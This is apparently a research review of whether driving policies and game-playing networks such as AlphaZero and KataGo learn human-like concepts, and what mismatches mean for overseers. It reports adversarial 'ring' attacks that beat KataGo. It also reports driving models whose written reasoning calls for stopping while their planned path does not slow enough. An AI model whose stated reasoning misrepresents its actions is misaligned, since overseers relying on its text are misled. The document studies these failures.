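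### Gaze and attribution maps

Ryu and Wallraven also recorded where the drivers looked and compared it with which parts of the picture influenced the models. For the models with public weights, they made attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an answer. If x_i is the value of pixel i and f is the model's score for its answer, the contribution is

x_i × ∂f/∂x_i,

that is, the pixel's value multiplied by how fast the score changes as the pixel changes.

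They divided each frame into seven kinds of area, such as vehicles, people, road surface and sky, and ranked them by gaze for the drivers and by attribution for the model. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of areas that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Seven areas make 21 pairs, so a tau of 0.62 means 17 pairs are in the same order and 4 are in opposite orders.

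InternVL-3 was the best of these models at the prediction task, but its rankings agreed with the drivers' rankings less than the drivers' rankings agreed with one another. The gap was about the same in all five time windows. In two example videos where the drivers' priorities were stable, tau was between 0.62 and 0.95. Agreement was lower in two examples where the drivers shifted their attention, for instance to an overhead sign.

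Human gaze should help the models if they miss accidents because they rely on the wrong parts of the picture. Ryu and Wallraven strengthened the image wherever people had looked, and F1 scores rose by about 4 per cent for the models with public weights and by less than 1 per cent for Gemini and o4-mini. Written instructions, such as "pay special attention to the vehicle", helped more, raising scores by about 7 and 6.5 per cent respectively. Neither kind of guidance noticeably changed how well InternVL-3's attribution agreed with human gaze, so closer agreement doesn't explain the better predictions.

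Better agreement didn't usually go with better predictions either. Ryu and Wallraven compared videos on which a model was more and less accurate, in accident and normal driving under three kinds of guidance. Agreement with human gaze differed significantly in only one of the six comparisons, for normal driving with written guidance (tau 0.48 against 0.36). That result was significant at the 1 per cent level, but six independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

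Attribution maps are weak evidence about a model's categories, partly because of the formula used to compute them. A pixel with a value near zero gets almost no attribution, even if the answer depends heavily on it. Depending on how the model scales its images, that could apply to the dark gap between two parked cars, where a careful driver would look for a child. The formula also measures only the effect of tiny changes. If a model is already certain of its answer because of a pedestrian, slightly changing the pedestrian's pixels may make no difference, although erasing the pedestrian would.

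Combining pixels into areas makes the map more stable, but for clip B it loses the important distinction between a driver watching the edge of the van for feet and a model responding to the van's brake lights. Both would rank "vehicles" highly. Gaze can also miss differences between observers. Huestegge and colleagues found that experienced and inexperienced drivers looked at hazards about equally soon but differed in how quickly they then responded.

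A model can also predict human gaze without learning to drive. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), general-purpose models predicted where people would look when searching a picture for an object, even when the object wasn't there. The paper suggests that such models could direct a car's attention to places where hazards may appear, though researchers would first need to test them on moving scenes. Driving also requires responding to hazards, such as by slowing down for a pedestrian.

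### Adding and removing hazards

Editing the scene tests more directly what a model's response depends on. Vasileva used a video editor to erase the road user involved in the accident from 207 clips. She compared these with versions in which the editor only changed that road user's colour, because any editing might affect the models. Half a second before the accident, erasing the road user reduced the models' warnings by 16 to 62 percentage points.

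Two people then checked 100 of the edited clips and found that the editing had removed the road user in 81. In those 81 clips, GPT-6 Astra's warnings fell by 77 points. In the other 19, no model's warnings changed reliably. The best of these models therefore warn largely because of the road user who is about to be in the accident.

Opus 5.5 still warned on 25 of the 81 successful edits. A person who watched the edited clips without knowing what had changed warned on six, only three of which were among those 25. In four of the six, the person cited the car's own swerve, which remained in the video after its cause was removed.

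Driving policies respond much less when researchers edit the scene. Yang and colleagues, who erased pedestrians from camera frames, also measured how much safer each of six policies' plans became when the pedestrian was visible. They used scenes in which the plan made without the pedestrian would pass within a metre of where the pedestrian was going to be. Their measure of hazard sensitivity is

HS = ¼ [ΔA + ΔC + ΔT + tanh(ΔS / 1 m)],

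where each Δ is the value with the pedestrian visible minus the value with the pedestrian erased. A is 1 if the plan avoids contact and 0 if it doesn't. C is the smallest gap between car and pedestrian, in metres and capped at 1. T is the time before the gap falls below a metre, as a share of the 2.5-second plan, and S is the average gap. The function tanh keeps the last term between −1 and 1.

For example, suppose seeing the pedestrian turns a collision into a miss by half a metre, delays the close approach by half a second and widens the average gap by half a metre. Then HS = ¼ (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.46) = 0.54. The policies scored between 0.00 and 0.10. Replacing the policy's plan with the human driver's actual path gave a score of 0.57.

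Yang and colleagues call the human figure a reference rather than an upper limit, because the driver's path could differ from the policy's for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian, such as a red light. But the policies' low scores don't depend on that comparison. For every policy, seeing the pedestrian caused a collision about as often as it prevented one. The benefit of seeing the pedestrian also didn't reliably increase as the scene required harder braking.

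Another reason some policies looked safe is that they planned to travel only a short distance. DiffusionDrive planned to cover half the distance that human drivers did, so it seldom reached the pedestrian. AutoVLA planned to go about as far as the human drivers. With the car's speed set to 8 m/s (18 mph), its plan hit the pedestrian in 32.1 per cent of cases when the pedestrian was visible and 29.8 per cent when the pedestrian was erased.

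These are open-loop tests, in which the policy produces a plan for a recorded moment but never drives the car. On the road, a policy makes a new plan several times a second, so it might brake harder as it gets closer to the pedestrian. It might also have slowed down earlier, but the test can't show this because the recorded driver or the researchers chose the starting speed. Open-loop tests therefore leave out much of what a category for potential hazards is supposed to do.

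Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, ran the opposite experiment, testing six driving models on real scenes to which they added a pedestrian or a stationary car. They placed it where the recorded car would arrive 0.5 to 2 seconds later. For the four models trained on one public collection of drives, seeing a pedestrian increased the share of safe plans by at most about 2 percentage points. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 did best. Its largest gain was 36 points, for a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead in scenes like those it was trained on, but 62 per cent of its plans there were still unsafe. Leaving out scenes where even hard braking could not have prevented a collision barely changed the results.

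When the researchers inserted a pedestrian, the written reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor usually changed to mention the pedestrian and call for slowing or stopping. But in most cases, the planned path did not slow the car enough to prevent a collision. A researcher who read only the text would conclude that the models had noticed the danger in time, but might conclude the opposite from the path alone.

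### Late braking in simulation

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving policies on 100 simulated routes. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that the policy drove the car and each action affected its next sensor inputs. LEAD uses cameras, lidar and radar, and SimLingo uses cameras only. The table shows the share of routes with at least one collision.

| Type of hazard | Routes | LEAD | SimLingo |
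|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crossing point | 10 | 70% | 50% |
| Road user hidden by a vehicle, building or corner | 15 | 60% | 40% |
| Work zone | 75 | 36% | 45% |

On one route, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. LEAD's camera showed the child 1.2 seconds before impact, but the policy alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. SimLingo's camera showed the child 0.65 seconds before impact. That policy didn't brake steadily either, and it hit the child at 35.9 km/h.

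If SimLingo was already travelling at about 35.9 km/h when the child appeared, it was 6.5 metres away and needed 6.2 metres to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road. Any delay, or a wet road, would have led to a collision. LEAD had more time but used it badly. Approaching more slowly would have helped both.

These results are more worrying than the open-loop ones because the policies could keep replanning and still hit people. Alpamayo-1.5 could also replan in Cercola and colleagues' simulations, but its collisions were eliminated only after the researchers added a penalty for passing a safe stopping point. The evidence also extends beyond two or three policies. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) added dangerous pedestrians to reconstructed scenes and found that the average driving score of seven models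 fell from 88.8 to 47.4. The models lost little of their ability to stay within the drivable area.

Sahu and colleagues didn't test human drivers on the same routes, and 10 or 15 routes are too few to estimate collision rates precisely. The rates also don't show whether the policies recognise places where someone might be hidden. Testing that would require comparing them with results from the same routes without the obstruction.

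### Inferring categories from behaviour

A model's early response can come from something other than the hazard. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) examines a safety score that a vision-language model produced by comparing images from simulated tasks with written captions. The score changed before the simulated agent touched a hazard, but the change was larger when hazards were far away, and it disappeared when the captions explicitly named collisions. The score probably reflected the general look of the scene. According to the paper, a policy's improvement also doesn't establish that the model perceives hazards.

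A driving policy that slowed early in clip B could likewise be responding to front gardens and kerbs. If so, it might not slow for a van on an unfamiliar road.

A late response doesn't prove that the model lacks the category, either. Theodoridis and colleagues retrained only the part of ReCogDrive that produces the path. ReCogDrive was one of the models that had barely reacted to inserted objects. The training examples showed the car braking for objects in its way and driving normally past objects beside its path, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake for every pasted image.

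Before retraining, the share of safe plans was 0.5 percentage points higher with the object in view than without it. After 276 training steps, the difference was 41.4 points. General driving performance hardly changed. The retrained model also braked for animals, which had not appeared in its training examples. In unedited scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, its share of safe plans rose from 6.8 to 54.2 per cent.

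The part that processes the image had not changed, so it probably already contained information about whether the path was blocked. Like a successful linear probe, this shows that the information was available, but not that the original policy used it. The experiment also involved objects in plain view, and a policy could encode "something is in the way" without encoding "someone could be behind that van".

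None of these editing experiments tested for the second category, because they all added or removed a visible road user. Clip B has no pedestrian to erase, so the researcher would have to compare speeds with and without the van, as described earlier, and record when experienced drivers start to slow down. If the drivers start slowing 30 metres before the van and the policy slows only when a foot appears, the policy reacts more than two seconds later than they do at 30 mph.

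## Evidence from chess and Go

Board games avoid several of the problems that make driving hard to study. Players have a large vocabulary of concepts, software can label millions of positions with many of them, and ratings measure skill directly. The best programs also play better than any person, so a mismatch between their representations and human concepts may mean that people are missing something. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, so any human concepts it contains didn't come from human games or captions.

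### How chess masters see a position

Chase and Simon (1973) concluded that chess masters are so good at reconstructing positions from memory because they remember familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. Masters did no better than weaker players when the pieces were placed randomly, so better general memory doesn't explain their advantage. A master can hold only about five chunks in short-term memory, but with four pieces in each, that makes 20 pieces. Later experiments found fewer and larger chunks, of up to 15 pieces, and sometimes an advantage for masters even on random boards.

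Chunks, the familiar groups of pieces that masters recognize as units, count as expert categories. Masters may know about 50,000 of them, and most have no name. The studies of chess programs described below mainly test for named concepts, such as a pinned pawn, so they don't show whether a network groups pieces as masters do.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. The search uses the network to explore possible continuations. During training, the network learns to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win.

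McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes to predict chess concepts from the network's 20 layers at many points during a million training steps. They used positions from 100,000 human games. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose programmers had written formulas for features such as king safety and threats. The researchers coded another 116 concepts themselves. They used the raw input, an untrained network and random labels as baselines.

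Many concepts were hard to decode from the network until about 32,000 training steps. From then on, decoding accuracy rose quickly over the early layers and usually levelled off by about layer 10. The table gives examples, some from a longer preprint of the same study by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021).

| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score for the position | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers, from 64,000 steps onwards |
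| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Accuracy rises throughout the network |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Best in early layers, then much worse in later ones |
| Number of pawns on squares of the bishop's colour | Poor even at its best |

Most of the concepts that the probes couldn't read involved pawns. This may be because the researchers penalised the probes for using many of the network's activations. Pawns usually outnumber every other type of piece, so a pawn concept may be spread across more activations.

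The researchers examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. AlphaZero's network probably accounts for the capture already, while Stockfish relies on search to find it. A probe's errors can therefore mean that the network has a slightly different concept from the one being tested.

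The probes alone don't show that AlphaZero uses these concepts, and McGrath and colleagues did not intervene on them. But they found that a simple formula based on the number of each kind of piece could partly predict the network's evaluation, and that the formula's piece values approached the textbook ones by 128,000 training steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games between successive versions of the network before seeing the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of what pieces were worth, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. The value of pieces also became important before king safety in the formulas.

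The chess network developed human concepts without human examples, which is some of the best evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. A second training run developed them in much the same way. But networks with similar concepts can still prefer different moves. In one well-known opening position, two of four training runs gave about 90 per cent probability to one reply, and the other two gave 86 to 89 per cent to another. Grandmasters consider the two replies equally good.

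### Later layers and newer studies

The later layers matter most when comparing policies with people, because they are closest to the choice of move. McGrath and colleagues also searched the network for patterns without using labels, but could not explain most of the ones they found in later layers.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar change in a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. Concepts such as control of the centre could be read from early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". McGrath and colleagues offer a less dramatic explanation for the decline in AlphaZero. The network may use a concept in an early calculation and then discard it, or store it in a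 form that a linear probe can't read.

The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied is rated about 2750 in ordinary chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. Its skill, like the masters' memory, seems to depend partly on familiar arrangements.

Go research has used labels that are closer to how people think during a game. According to *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), Tomlin and colleagues showed in 2022 that the internal activity of Go networks could predict which terms human commentators would use about a position, such as "atari", a threat to capture stones on the next move. The same paper cites work on a language model that plays Go, which sometimes recommended a suitable move but misused Go terms when explaining it.

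A network can also represent the right move but choose another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, learned preferences can override the network's own look-ahead. A probe that detected the look-ahead would therefore be a poor guide to the move the network plays.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

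Probes can find only concepts that someone has already labelled. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people might not have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same point in a rejected one. The method finds the direction v that minimises

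Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every t.

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the rejected one. Minimising the sum keeps most of the direction's entries at or near zero. The researchers reversed the inequality for concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

They then tested whether each concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. A comparison student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

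A novelty test eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each concept's direction from the network's main patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games, and again from its patterns in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both tests. The novelty test measures what is unusual in human play, as AlphaZero's network represents it, so a concept that passes might still be one that grandmasters know but rarely have a chance to use.

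Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, still without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
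| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made it possible to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, so probably only the combination was new. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

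### What four grandmasters can show

With only four grandmasters, all of them would improve by chance one time in 16 if each were equally likely to improve or get worse. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. However, a standard error calculated from those rises and falls would be at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

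The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The grandmasters may have learned that strange-looking moves tended to be correct, and searched for such moves in the second set of puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players already look for unusual ideas. Random differences in difficulty could also have contributed to the gains, since the player with the lowest initial score gained most and the player with the highest gained least. Researchers could separate these explanations by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, as Schut and colleagues did with the student network.

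The researchers also treated AlphaZero's move as the correct answer when scoring the players. The study is reasonable evidence that very strong players can learn to predict more of AlphaZero's choices from about a dozen examples, but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts the researchers had extracted.

Even the researchers found the concepts hard to describe. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) instead looks for plain-language concepts that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones. Its explanations are easier to read, but they describe why a move is good, which may not be why a particular network chose it.

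### The ring that Go programs misjudge

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They found that KataGo misjudges large groups that form a ring. The opponent leads KataGo to build such a group, then surrounds and captures it.

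The opponent beat KataGo in 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 72 per cent even when KataGo used 10 million steps. But the opponent loses to amateurs, who don't make KataGo's mistake. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the opponent's method from game records and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help.

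KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before it lost the ring of stones. The driving policies that Jeon and colleagues probed showed a similarly late signal before collisions.

Other programs have the same weakness, so if the programs did converge on similar representations, the similarity extends to this mistake. Without further training, the opponent won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, and people using the method have beaten several more programs.

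### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attack had stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacking program further, and it started beating KataGo again. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested attacks on later versions of KataGo.

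| KataGo version | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0 of 50 |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |

The attackers trained a different opponent each time, so these figures don't show that KataGo was getting worse. More search also helped KataGo. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR AI, the attack on the December 2023 version won only 27 per cent of games when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search.

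The researchers also tried repeated rounds of training in which one program learned to attack and the other to defend. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that a new ring attack beat the resulting defender in 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer didn't remove the weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that variants of the ring attack beat all three defences.

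Some new failures did not involve rings. *Positional adversarial training* describes one in which the retrained KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and the attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 search steps.

### A missing concept or a failed calculation

KataGo could hardly play so well without some representation of which groups are in danger of capture. But it might lack the general concept and rely on many patterns that work for ordinary shapes. Or it might have the concept but miscalculate whether it applies to a group that forms a ring.

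Wang and colleagues studied KataGo's mistakes in judging rings of stones. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. KataGo's activity was similar in both up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few places in layer 26. Retraining on ring positions changed the activity in the same places. The network therefore responds to whether the ring is complete, and this response seems to be connected with the mistakes. But the researchers didn't test whether altering this activity improves KataGo's judgement.

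A participant in a forum discussion, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, counts KataGo's failure as evidence against natural abstractions, but says that how serious it is depends on what retraining can fix. KataGo may almost have the right concept, with one or two bugs, or it may have a huge number of errors that attackers can keep finding. New ring attacks kept working in the later contests, which makes one or two bugs less likely. But the attacks also became harder to find, so the contests don't show that attackers could keep finding new ones indefinitely.

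Another possible explanation is that the loss lies too many moves ahead for the network to detect. A comment on *Beyond the Board* suggests this for some of the newer attacks. It is less convincing for the original ring attack, which usually worked even when the network used 10 million search steps.

Researchers could train a probe on ordinary shapes to predict whether KataGo is about to lose a group, then test it on rings. If the probe worked on rings up to layer 25 and failed afterwards, the network would have had the right information and lost it. If it failed on rings in every layer, the network's concept might be limited to ordinary shapes, or the information could be in a form the probe can't read. Replacing the activity in layer 26 with activity from the broken ring would then test whether that layer causes the mistake.

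For now, it seems more likely that KataGo miscalculates than that it lacks the concept entirely. Still, its working category is narrower than an amateur's, because an amateur can count the empty points around a group of any shape, while KataGo's evaluation becomes unreliable when the group forms a ring.

### What carries over to driving

The Go results are a reason to be cautious about judging a policy by its average performance. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring before they did. Ordinary games rarely tested the weakness. Ordinary driving may likewise be poor evidence of how a policy responds when someone steps out from behind a van. Unlike the Go attackers, other road users don't usually try to make a car fail, but a large fleet will meet unusual situations anyway.

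The same repairs also apply here. A driving policy that has learned in training to slow for parked vans may still drive too fast past a hedge or a bus shelter. Engineers should test it on kinds of obstruction they left out of training, as well as on new pictures of vans.

AlphaZero learned human concepts, but this result is harder to apply to policies trained by behaviour cloning. AlphaZero's network was trained to predict the winner as well as the move to play, and it could be trained on as many games as necessary. Behaviour cloning only trains a policy to copy recorded actions. This difference may matter because in maze experiments by Halvagal and colleagues, changing the training method was enough to change how a network grouped positions.

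Chess also has no hidden pieces. Its closest concept to a potential hazard is the threat of checkmate in one move, because the danger has not yet happened, but a program can find every such threat by checking the opponent's legal moves. In clip B, the driving policy cannot calculate whether someone is standing behind the van. It has to learn from experience or from people that someone might be. AlphaZero's ability to represent checkmate threats is therefore weak evidence about whether a driving policy will represent hidden pedestrians.

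Fixed rules also make a new concept easier to check. If AlphaZero chooses a strange move, players can play out the consequences and see who wins. If a driving policy passes parked vans faster than experienced drivers do, it may have learned which vans are safe to pass quickly, or it may just have been lucky. One uneventful drive can't show which, and in driving there is less reason to assume that the machine's judgment is better than that of skilled humans.

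Schut and colleagues' method could still be useful for driving models. GTRS, discussed earlier, scores many candidate paths and chooses one, so researchers could compare its activity for chosen and rejected paths. They would need experienced drivers or a simulator to judge whether the resulting concept was worth learning, because any mistake in the concept might also be in the model's own scores.

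## What mismatches mean for people who supervise the policy

An overseer has to predict what a driving policy will do, both when sitting in the driver's seat and when deciding whether to put a new version on the road. People tend to predict this by assuming that the policy sorts situations as they do. A safety driver who has seen the car slow for parked vans will expect it to slow for a hedge that hides a driveway, because both block the view. A mismatch is dangerous when it makes a prediction like this wrong and the overseer fails to step in. Other mismatches are harmless, and in a few cases the policy's category may be better.

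### Six kinds of mismatch

| Mismatch | How it shows | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| A category is missing | Probes for hidden places fail in every layer, and removing the van doesn't change the car's speed | Trusting the car near parked vans because it brakes well for visible pedestrians |
| Two categories are merged | One feature responds both to parked vans and to vans queuing in traffic, and the car treats them alike | Taking the right behaviour beside one van as a sign that the policy can tell them apart |
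| One category is split | Separate features respond to vans and to hedges, each covering part of the drivers' group | Testing the car with vans and assuming that the result holds for hedges |
| A category has no human counterpart | No label fits the feature, and drivers can't predict which clips activate it | Giving it a familiar name, or dismissing it as noise |
| The right category has the wrong effect | A probe finds the concept, but changing it alters the wrong action or none | Seeing the concept on a display and assuming that the car will act on it |
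| The right category comes too late | The feature becomes active after experienced drivers have started to slow down | Relying on a warning that leaves no time to respond |

A policy with no category for parked vans could still be safe if it drove slowly on every residential street. It would waste time, but an overseer who expected it to be careful near vans would be right. Merging two categories is harmless if the same action suits both, now and later in the drive, and it could even be an improvement. A roof sensor can detect what is behind some parked cars that block a driver's view, so a policy might reasonably treat such a car like an empty kerb, provided the sensor could also detect a small child behind the car.

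When a policy splits a human category into parts, the split may reflect a useful distinction, such as that between a van whose driver is unloading and one that has stood empty all day. The danger is that engineers will repair a fault in one part and assume they have repaired the whole category. Features with no human counterpart are harder to judge. Chess players can check AlphaZero's unusual choices by playing out the moves, but an equivalent check in driving would need records of braking and collisions from a great many trips.

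A concept with the wrong effect is usually, but not always, a fault. The "car ahead" feature that influenced one model's traffic-light score could help when a lorry hides the lights. Late recognition can also be harmless, because a computer can brake sooner than a person after recognising a danger. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond and the policy needs 0.3, the policy can recognise the danger 1.2 seconds later than the driver and still brake at the same moment. This faster response doesn't help in clip A, where the pedestrian steps out from behind the van too close for a car at 30 mph to stop.

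Engineers can rarely tell from one incident which kind of mismatch caused it. If a car passes a van too fast, its policy may lack the category skilled drivers use, may have it without using it, or may recognise the van too late. Each fault needs a different repair, so engineers have to probe the policy, intervene on its features and check when those features become active before choosing a repair.

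### A missing category in Tempe

Engineers chose the classes in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, so the crash is not evidence about learned features, but investigators could follow the mistake almost second by second. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives this sequence for the woman pushing her bicycle across the road:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
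| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

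The software had a class for pedestrians but no category for people who cross away from a crosswalk, since its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It could still have predicted that she would cross, by extrapolating from her movement, if it had classified her as a pedestrian and kept that label. The missing category and the unstable labels therefore made each other worse.

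An experienced driver might also have inferred from the surroundings that people crossed there. According to the NTSB, the wide central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, along with four signs telling pedestrians not to cross. In a 24-hour count three months later, the city recorded 66 pedestrians on that stretch, though a nearby event probably raised the number. The software's four classes were all for objects, so none could represent a place where people were likely to cross.

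Uber's engineers knew that the software might mistake harmless situations for emergencies, so they designed it to wait one second before braking when it calculated that avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s². The delay was meant to allow time to check the danger or let the operator take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit the woman at roughly 17 mph instead of 39.

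The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about a second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It also found that Uber had done too little to prevent this complacency.

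The fleet's record could easily have encouraged that complacency. In the 18 months before the crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and the Uber car hit something in only two of them. In most of the others, another vehicle hit the Uber car. A record like this is weak evidence about whether the system lacks a category, because the cars may hardly ever have met a person crossing in the dark away from a crosswalk.

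Investigators could read the labels afterwards, but the operator's tablet showed only a navigation screen. An alarm triggered when the labels switched might have been useful, even though none of the labels was right. At 45 mph, an alarm 3.8 seconds before impact would have given the operator about 2.4 seconds to start braking at 7 m/s² and still stop in time. Whether such an alarm would have been practical depends on how often the labels switched when nothing was wrong.

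Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake in an emergency without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation doesn't show which change mattered most.

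A similar table of object classes for the Santa Monica collision would probably show nothing wrong, since Waymo says its system detected the child immediately. Whether the car was cautious enough before then depends on how the system represented a street outside a school. If it used learned numbers, investigators can't tell what they mean just by looking at them.

### Three surprises on a test track

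One way to make learned numbers readable is to force a policy's decisions through concepts with names. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, did this with an experimental planner from Motional, a company that develops driverless taxis. The planner receives a list of detected objects, considers 146 possible paths and scores each by how closely it resembles human driving. If z is its representation of a path, the last layer computes the score r = R(z). Their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, replaces that layer with two new ones:

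c = C(z)

r′ = R′(c).

C turns the representation into eight or ten values, each with a name such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and R′ scores the path from those values alone. This is a form of concept bottleneck, which the next section covers. The researchers left the rest of the network unchanged and trained the two layers together, so that the values would match labels for the type of scene and the chosen path would match the original planner's. In simulation, CW-Net's driving differed from the original's by less than 1 per cent on every measure.

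The researchers then ran the system in a real car on a private track, where they encountered surprises they hadn't planned. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and a screen showed the concept values as percentages.

In one case, the car kept stopping just before a zone for picking up and dropping off passengers. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", defined as within 3 metres. When the driver moved the car further from a row of parked cars and switched self-driving back on, the value fell and the car drove on. For this event, however, the researchers used a different design, in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original scoring layer instead of feeding into it. The displayed values therefore had no direct effect on the decision, and the evidence that the parked cars mattered comes mainly from what happened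 when the driver moved the car.

At another spot, the car always stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with almost the same pattern of speeds and concept values, which rules out the cone as the cause. The result also suggests that the planner put an empty piece of track in the same category as the approach to a stopped vehicle. It is still unclear what in the scene triggered this.

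In the third surprise, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. After noticing this over repeated tests, the driver began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up the planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had stopped the car.

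The cyclist case is the most useful of the three to an overseer, because the car's behaviour gave no sign of a problem. A test engineer who watched only the stops would have concluded that the planner recognised cyclists. The fault was unusually simple, though, and a missing input is easier to confirm than a category that a network failed to learn. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), an account by one of the paper's senior authors, describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps".

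### What a weak concept classifier can tell an overseer

CW-Net's classifier was often wrong about the driving situation. Averaged over its concepts, precision was 23 per cent, recall 77 per cent and the F1 score 0.31. The F1 score was 0.82 for whether the car was moving slowly, but close to zero for cyclists.

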